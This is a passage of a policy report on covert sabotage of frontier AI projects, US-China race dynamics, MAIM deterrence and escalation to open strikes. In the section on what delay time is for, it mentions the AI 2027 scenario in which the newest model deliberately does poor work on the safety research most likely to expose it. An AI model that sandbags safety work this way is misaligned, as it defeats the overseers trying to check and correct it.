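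This finding led several of the scenario's writers to change their forecasts. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported almost no change in their expectations. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. These forecasters now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

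The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

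What happens next is even less certain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that skeptics expect compute shortages and the time needed to build factories to stretch the process over decades.

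The forecasters pushed their median date back by a year and a half in July 2025, then brought it forward in 2026. The methods that Lifland and colleagues used in November give dates for a superhuman AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. A saboteur who wants to time a six-week delay for the decisive moment can't currently predict that moment to within a year.

### How far ahead the United States is

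Estimates of the American lead from the autumn of 2026 mostly agree with the earlier figures of six to eight months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), a New York Times article from September, reports that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months. In November, Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and wrote that the United States had roughly seven times China's compute.

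*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap between the two countries' top models at about 3%, the smallest on record. The same models could also be six months apart, because a difference in test scores doesn't show how long the gap would take to close, which might be a week or a year.

The lead may also vary by ability. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, in most assessments, China either already has models as good at hacking as America's new ones or will have them in just under a year. Outsiders also can't test the unreleased models that companies use for their own research.

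A rival can also close a lead by theft, without delaying anyone. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

### Six weeks against two different leads

Suppose sabotage stops the leading project for six weeks while its rival keeps working. We can measure the gap between them in weeks of work at the pace before AI sped up research. A two-month lead is about nine weeks of work, and a 12-month lead is 52. At that pace, the rival does six weeks of work during the stoppage. If AI has tripled the speed of both projects, the rival does 18 weeks' worth.

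| Lead before the delay | Research speed | Work the rival does in six weeks | Lead left, in weeks of old-pace work | Time the trailing project needs to catch up to that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | normal | 6 weeks | 3 | 3 weeks |
| 2 months | triple | 18 weeks | none, the rival is 9 ahead | 3 weeks, for the former leader |
| 12 months | normal | 6 weeks | 46 | 10½ months |
| 12 months | triple | 18 weeks | 34 | 11 weeks |

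At normal research speed, the delay only shortens the two-month lead and barely affects the 12-month lead. At triple speed, it reverses the two-month lead and removes about a third of the 12-month lead.

The result depends on whether the leader built its lead before or after research sped up. A rival can cover nine weeks of old-pace work in three weeks at triple speed, so acceleration had already shortened the lead before any sabotage. If the rival were instead two calendar months behind at the faster pace, it would have about 26 weeks of old-pace work to make up. A six-week delay would then leave the leader just under three weeks ahead, as it does at normal speed. A lead estimated in months is therefore hard to use without knowing how fast both projects are moving.

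The table also favors the rival by assuming that AI speeds up both projects equally. A project that is behind usually has weaker AI to help it. In one version of their November model, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If a rival six months behind gets the May speedup today, the leader loses about ten weeks of old-pace work in a six-week stoppage, while the rival does only about seven.

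The difference is much greater in *AI 2027*. In August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is ten. If OpenBrain were stopped for six weeks, it would lose nearly three years of algorithmic progress at the human pace. Yet DeepCent might not catch up. OpenBrain's multiplier was already ten in June, so it has done 20 to 50 months of human-pace work in the two months since. DeepCent would need two to five months to do the same amount, which is longer than the six-week stop.

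A six-week delay would remove 15–23% of the present American lead of six to nine months if the pace of AI progress stayed the same, and 46–69% if both countries suddenly went three times as fast. Tripling overall progress would take a multiplier of about five, since compute would still grow at its usual rate. That is well above METR's central estimate for Anthropic, though it could perhaps be reached soon if the acceleration continues.

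### Faster repairs and less time to prepare

So far the delay has been fixed at six weeks, but faster research also changes how much delay a given act of sabotage causes. In the example at the start of this report, a hidden fault wastes 30% of a project's output for three months and makes it 0.9 months late. If the same fault affected a project working three times as fast, also for three months, the project would lose 27 units of work instead of nine. It would also make up the lost work three times as fast, so it would still be 0.9 months late.

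The target gains only if it finds the fault sooner. If AI cuts the time to detection from three months to one, the delay falls to 0.3 months and the loss falls back to nine units, the same as the slower project lost. Detection therefore has to speed up as much as research does to keep the amount of lost work constant.

Speed gives better protection against a one-time loss. If an attack destroys nine units of finished work, the faster project redoes them in 0.3 months. But AI researchers can't make a factory deliver a large power transformer within a week. If a project running at triple speed has to wait six months for one and can't move its work elsewhere, it loses research that would have taken 18 months at the old pace. As research accelerates, damage to equipment becomes more serious relative to damage to software or data.

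Preparation time may be the bigger obstacle for the attacker. In *AI 2027*, only nine months pass between the first superhuman coder, in March 2027, and superintelligence in December. Stuxnet took five years to develop. An attacker that started preparing when research began to accelerate would probably be too late. Starting earlier would mean keeping access while the target replaced software, moved machines and tightened security.

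In the scenario, Chinese leaders expect only one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain will improve its security once it notices the theft. They can steal a weaker model now or wait for a better one and risk being shut out. A saboteur with only one way in faces a similar choice. Acting early gives the target time to recover and learn to protect itself, but a saboteur who waits until each week matters more risks losing access.

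### Whether AI makes covert attacks stronger

AI could shorten the attacker's preparation. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper, that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, work within complicated secrecy rules and find enough experts. He expects AI agents to relieve mainly the shortage of experts, and thinks this will greatly increase what cyber operations can achieve.

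More experts would help an attacker get into more systems sooner, but not necessarily delay an AI project by a chosen amount. That requires predicting the effects of an attack, which the Allies got wrong when they attacked Germany's heavy water. AI might help an attacker work out which training run its rival is waiting for, but only if the attacker can get that information and it stays true long enough to use. In terms of Maschmeyer's trilemma, AI seems likely to increase speed and perhaps intensity, but a gain in control is less obvious.

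AI models are rapidly getting better at hacking. Just Security cites tests by Irregular, a security research firm, in which leading models went from solving almost none of the expert-level challenges in mid-2025 to 60% by late fall. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that the simpler tests are now too easy for AI and recommends adding defenders who can detect an attack and fight back. Sabotage meant to stay hidden for months depends on avoiding such defenders, so a high score against an undefended system is weak evidence that the sabotage would succeed.

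CAIS's *AISN #71* describes a wave of attacks on software that AI companies use. The attackers stole valuable private data and gained hidden access to developers' computers. Google's security researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. A saboteur would first need this kind of access, but using it to slow research without being noticed is harder.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and the company that builds the best hacking model can test its own systems before anyone else has one as good. CSIS warns that American defenders have little time to use this advantage before China catches up. A trailing project may have to defend itself with weaker AI than its opponent has. AI should therefore help a leader sabotage a follower more than it helps a follower sabotage the leader.

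Even so, the American attacks in *AI 2027* fail, although OpenBrain's AI is nearly as good as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies. The scenario predicts that isolation will matter more than skill. However, even an isolated project could prevent anyone from copying its model and still overlook a fault that somebody had introduced. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, rates separately how well projects protect their models and their research secrets, but both ratings are about theft.

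AI will probably make it faster for intruders to get into a project and for defenders to remove them. That favors brief disruptions over faults that stay hidden for months, which is how Stuxnet had most of its effect.

### What the time is for

A state that wants to catch up needs the longest delay, unless the race is already close. At today's pace it would have to stop the leading American project for six to nine months, longer than the two to five months that Stuxnet probably caused. In the scenario, DeepCent would need a delay of two to five months. The attacker must also keep its own project running at full speed throughout.

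A leader that sabotages its rival may want time for safety work instead. If it is two months ahead and delays the rival by six weeks, it could pause for almost 15 weeks without falling behind. That may not be enough time to check much of its AI's work. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3, the model after Agent-2, does in one. If "several" means three, 15 weeks of checking covers five weeks of AI work. The company could ask its AI to help, but by September in the scenario, its newest model is deliberately doing poor work on the safety research most likely to expose it.

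Sabotaging the leading company is a less reliable way to make AI safer. Stopping its chips also stops the safety experiments that run on them, and a company that has lost six weeks may test less to make up the time.

The time needed for negotiation depends on what the two sides want to agree on. Six weeks might be enough to arrange a short pause if both leaders already wanted one. An agreement that each side can verify would probably take years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the pace of AI development was a possible subject for the talks, but Volz and Metz reported low expectations of any serious accord because the two sides distrusted each other so much. Evidence of sabotage would probably have increased that distrust. In the scenario, American officials ignore Chinese offers of arms control because they would rather increase their lead.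 A delay that reduced their lead might make them more willing to talk, provided they didn't discover who had caused it.

Preparing for military action could take the least time, if most of the work is already done. A few weeks are enough to move ships and aircraft into position, but not to learn how a well-protected site works, which took years at Fordow. The other side can also use those weeks to copy its models to other sites and strengthen its air defenses. A state that hadn't chosen its targets before the delay began would probably gain little from six weeks.

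## Whether weak covert means push states toward open force

Covert sabotage might delay a leading AI project by weeks or a few months, which is too little for a state that fears permanent domination by a rival. Such a state might bomb the project instead. Bombing followed covert action against two nuclear programs. American bombers attacked Vemork after the plant recovered from sabotage, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran after years of secret operations. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both can.

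A state that moves from failed sabotage to an open strike has to believe four things:

- It can't tolerate the rival's project.
- Covert action won't stop the project.
- An open strike has a better chance.
- The risk of war is better than letting the project continue.

If it doubts any of these, it has reason to try something else.

### The case for worrying

*Against racing to AGI* predicts that governments will guard AI projects much more closely as the stakes rise. A project could also use large numbers of AI systems to fix weaknesses in its software, and better surveillance to catch intruders. A rival that wanted to deter the project might then have only missiles left to threaten it with. In the paper's example, a state wrongly believes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI so far in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has started hiding its work. To uphold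 its threat, the state considers firing missiles at the data center, which would risk a nuclear war.

Limits on sabotage could make deterrence unstable even if AI projects have imperfect security. According to the paper, this could happen if just one important state lacked the means for sabotage, or if sabotage did too little damage to an especially worrying project. Even states with leading cyber forces have, by the paper's account, carried out few very damaging cyberattacks in recent wars. Sabotage may already be too weak, since Stuxnet probably delayed Iran's nuclear program by only two to five months.

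### What changes when sabotage stops working

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when losing a covert option leads a state to strike openly. Suppose the state would lose 100 units if its rival's project succeeded. An open strike has a 60% chance of preventing this, so it saves 60 units on average, minus the expected losses from any war that follows. With covert sabotage, the state loses 10 units on average through exposure and retaliation.

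| Expected cost of war | Chance that sabotage works | Net value of sabotage | Net value of a strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 30 | 20 | sabotage |
| 40 | 5% | −5 | 20 | strike |
| 70 | 40% | 30 | −10 | sabotage |
| 70 | 5% | −5 | −10 | neither |

Making the project harder to sabotage leads the state to bomb it when the expected cost of war is 40, but to give up on force when that cost is 70. Weak covert means therefore can't make a strike worthwhile by themselves. They push the state toward a strike only when it already prefers one to doing nothing and has held back because sabotage was the better option.

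How the project protects itself also matters. If it spreads its work over many sites, a strike might have only a 30% chance of success. The state would then save 30 units on average but lose 40 by striking, so it would do better to leave the project alone. Security is most likely to provoke a strike when it keeps out hackers but leaves everything in one exposed building.

### Would a state find the project intolerable?

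Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a state fully automated AI research, it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons. They add that even allies would have reason to fear such a project, because the state could lose control of it.

It would be very hard to disable all of a country's nuclear weapons. Oscar Delaney of the think tank IAPS points out that governments can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attack might still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, suggests that nuclear arsenals may be quite resistant. A government that trusted its surviving warheads would have less reason to start a war over a rival's AI.

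Decisions about war depend on what leaders believe, and the evidence about what China's leaders believe is mixed. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but isn't the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, since the owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that China's state security minister described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. This shows that a senior official sees American AI as a security problem, though not necessarily as a route to American domination.

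A state may also misjudge how close its rival is to AGI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far anyone has got. She therefore thinks faster development could be more stable. Faster development would shorten the period in which a state might attack by mistake, but it would leave less time to correct a mistaken belief.

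### Would a strike work, and would its risks be acceptable?

A project that resists sabotage may also survive bombing. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data center, move the training elsewhere or put its machines underground. In the simulation of destroyed computing power, even very large attacks delayed superintelligence by only about one to five years. *Against racing to AGI* adds that algorithms and chips would keep improving after a strike, until developers no longer needed huge data centers to go beyond today's most advanced AI. A state that relied on force would therefore have to strike repeatedly, at targets that became harder to find.

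In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how likely a state is to start a preventive war over AGI. They list the factors that have made preventive war more or less likely, apply them to AGI and work through three scenarios. They conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

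This reverses the usual picture of a desperate follower attacking the leader. A state that already has AGI may expect to win a war, while a follower would be attacking a stronger opponent. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the leader's covert means matter most. In *AI 2027*, the American government is ahead and plans strikes on Chinese data centers after its cyberattacks fail. However, the finding rests on political judgment about a situation that has never arisen, and "low" could mean 1% or 10%.

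The risk of war may also deter open attacks less once fighting has started for another reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney's IAPS article observes that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish. The 2026 attacks on Amazon's and Yandex's data centers fit this pattern, since both took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. A war over Taiwan could therefore lead to strikes on data centers even if covert sabotage was still working.

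### Delaney's estimates

Delaney put numbers on the claims behind MAIM, the plan to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. For simplicity he assumed that the United States leads and China does the sabotage. His IAPS article gives these probabilities, each assuming that the claims above it are true:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
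| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. But by his definitions, the first two claims are enough for a six-month delay, and together they have a probability of 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17%, China delays American AI by six months or more and the United States doesn't back down. That is the most dangerous outcome in his scheme, though it needn't end in war.

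These are one researcher's judgments, and they don't measure how often failed sabotage leads to open force. The attacks he counts range from hacking and deniable damage to killings, missile strikes and even nuclear weapons, and he thinks the milder ones are much more likely. But his threshold is a six-month delay, which is longer than Stuxnet probably achieved, so the attacks China is most likely to choose are also the least likely to meet it. Either the 60% estimate is too high, or much of it depends on repeated sabotage or open attacks. If covert means became even weaker, the total probability should fall, but open attacks would make up a larger share of it.

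### The MAIM authors' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Without a shared understanding, states might attack too early because of poor intelligence or a sudden breakthrough. They want states to adopt a ladder of gradually harsher responses and to single out fully automated AI research as especially provocative. A rival could then keep working on AI by less threatening methods. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that others see the protection as an escalation.

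But Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of the worry about weak covert means. They write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They also think other states could justifiably consider "sober next steps" if a rival hardened its project and refused to negotiate. Both sides therefore agree that a well-protected project can make open force more likely. They disagree about whether states would leave their projects exposed, and whether threats would stay limited if they did.

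Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats to sabotage AI would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is known, and both sides understand in advance that the victim can almost certainly strike back. AI projects progress gradually and partly out of sight, and an attacker may be hard to identify. Nobody knows whether sabotage would work, and governments don't yet share an understanding of what would provoke it.

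Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat doesn't need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. MAIM also doesn't need retaliation or a known saboteur, since it works by preemption. This reply addresses several of the contrasts with nuclear weapons, but relying on preemption makes the uncertain effect of sabotage more important. Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack without ever taking place, but if the threat of preemption doesn't stop a state from pursuing superintelligence, the preemption itself has to succeed.

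In a 2025 commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that even a believable threat might not persuade a rival to stop, because stopping would have "essentially the same" result as being sabotaged, the loss of its program. Weak sabotage strengthens this objection, because a rival will continue if doing so means losing only a few weeks and stopping means giving up the program.

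Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, since a threat aimed only at fully automated research lets the rival keep the rest of its program. But fully automated research may be the part the rival values most. To change the rival's mind, a state would have to threaten something worse than a delay of a few weeks.

The RAND analysts also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider them self-defense against a state seeking total power. Stability depends less on who is right than on how the target sees the threats, and few governments would regard the sabotage of their leading companies as another country's self-defense.

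### Mutual sabotage and plans for strikes

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, which has a single round, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. Adding new superweapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, that build up over time.

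A game like this shows which choices follow from assumed gains and losses, but not how real leaders would weigh them. Sabotage is the best choice in Root's first game because its assumed gains outweigh its losses. If it delayed a project by only a few weeks and carried a serious risk of exposure, that might no longer be true, and the two countries might leave each other's projects alone. They would turn to preemptive strikes only if they thought strikes would leave them better off, which is the same condition as in the calculation above.

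Some American analysts already want the government to examine open force. CNAS wants officials to run an exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the options Stokes discusses include bombing Chinese data centers.

The report assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is close or already exists, so it isn't a forecast that the United States will need such plans. Stokes also concedes that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight, which would leave officials with no clear moment to act.

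An exercise could show officials, before a crisis forces them to decide, how little a strike would achieve. But it could also make bombing seem like a normal policy option. China would probably take the planning as a reason to move its most important work underground, much as Iran did after the explosion at Natanz.

### Sabotage that provokes without delaying

Weak sabotage can also start a conflict by itself. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wilkins quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". These views are compatible if they refer to different amounts of damage. A fault that delays a company by three weeks is unlikely to start a war, but the victim could well respond with similar sabotage.

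If a secret operation delays a rival by 0.9 months and the rival's reply delays the attacker by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change, but both tighten their security and trust each other less. The next operation will be harder, so each has fewer options short of open force. If the rival is the better saboteur, the attacker also loses ground.

A secret attack is also a poor warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But engineers who blame a defective chip won't notice the warning, and a government that can't identify the attacker won't know whose line it crossed. The attacker could privately admit what it did, but would then give up the deniability that made covert action safer than a strike.

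### Alternatives to force

A state that can't sabotage a project might steal from it instead. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a follower could stay competitive by stealing the leader's model, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. But security that keeps out saboteurs will usually keep out thieves too. A thief also needs enough chips to use what it steals, which is a particular problem for China.

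Export controls slow a rival openly and without violence. They suit a state that controls part of the supply chain and acts early, because they limit the chips a rival can get in the future but don't take away the ones it has. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Probably none of the covert operations described here delayed a whole program for that long.

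A follower could also try to work faster. If it expects to stay close behind, it has less reason to attack, and IAPS lists this expectation among the reasons China might hold back. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that a country that starts racing may convince its opponent to race too.

The paper illustrates this with a simple game. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Racing alone earns no more than 3 because, according to the paper, winning probably wouldn't bring real dominance. If both race, each gets 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. A country that trusts its rival not to race gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The paper therefore recommends agreements that each side can check, with penalties for breaking them.

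CNAS reports that the leaders of the two governments discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a leading Beijing university, has called for AI safety to be an important topic at future high-level meetings. Talks may not lead to limits on AI, but they give each side a way to ask about a suspicious project before attacking it.

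The leader could also try to make its project less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage against them. It might only need to reduce their fear enough that war seems the worse option. Delaney doubts that a promise could bind a country that no longer had any equals. He suggests building the promise into the AI, with rules that forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments or to help build a successor without the same rules. Rivals would still need some way to check that the AI had these rules.

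Finally, a state could accept that its rival may win the AI race and prepare for that outcome. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. Acceptance is most attractive to a state that expects its nuclear weapons to keep protecting it. It has little appeal to leaders who expect their rival to dominate them totally, but they would find every other alternative on this list inadequate too.

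### Should projects stay vulnerable?

If hardening a project makes it more likely to be bombed, governments could deliberately leave projects open to milder attacks. Delaney's IAPS article suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want AI projects to reach the highest of five security levels, at which they could withstand attacks by the best-resourced states. Below that level, foreign governments could see more of what a project was doing and interfere without missiles. Most AI companies are currently vulnerable, though not by design. *Against racing to AGI* puts them at level two or three and expects the top two levels to take much longer than a few months to reach.

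The main drawback is theft. An intruder who can interfere with a model's training may well be able to copy the model. Theft doesn't slow anything down, although a reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts it as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between states. A stolen model gives a second country powerful AI, perhaps with fewer safeguards, and creates another copy for someone else to steal. If a criminal or terrorist group obtained a copy, neither government could deter its misuse by threatening data centers.

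A company could in principle reach level four, which should keep out criminals, and stop there, but AI is making hackers more capable. A weakness that only a leading intelligence service can exploit this year may be within reach of much smaller groups next year. The company would have to keep improving its security just to remain equally vulnerable, and it could easily misjudge how far to go.

Leaving the buildings exposed instead of the models would reduce the risk of theft, because a rival could damage a data center without copying anything. Delaney suggests putting data centers in remote places, away from important military and civilian infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. But this would make physical attacks less harmful without preserving a way to interfere quietly, so it would do more to limit the consequences of open force than to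 prevent its use.

Governments may prefer the opposite policy anyway. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its data centers, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. This would keep the chance of a decisive American victory, and they don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreements about what would provoke an attack. However, a rival would then be unable to see what the project is doing and could threaten it only with missiles, which are the conditions *Against racing to AGI* warns about.

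Inspections could give a rival some of the information it would otherwise get through weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers will eventually supplement spying and sabotage. A company could then protect its model from thieves while showing foreign inspectors that it wasn't automating its research. But the inspectors would have to see enough to be convinced without learning enough to steal the model or plan an attack. A government that found a violation would also still have to decide how to respond.
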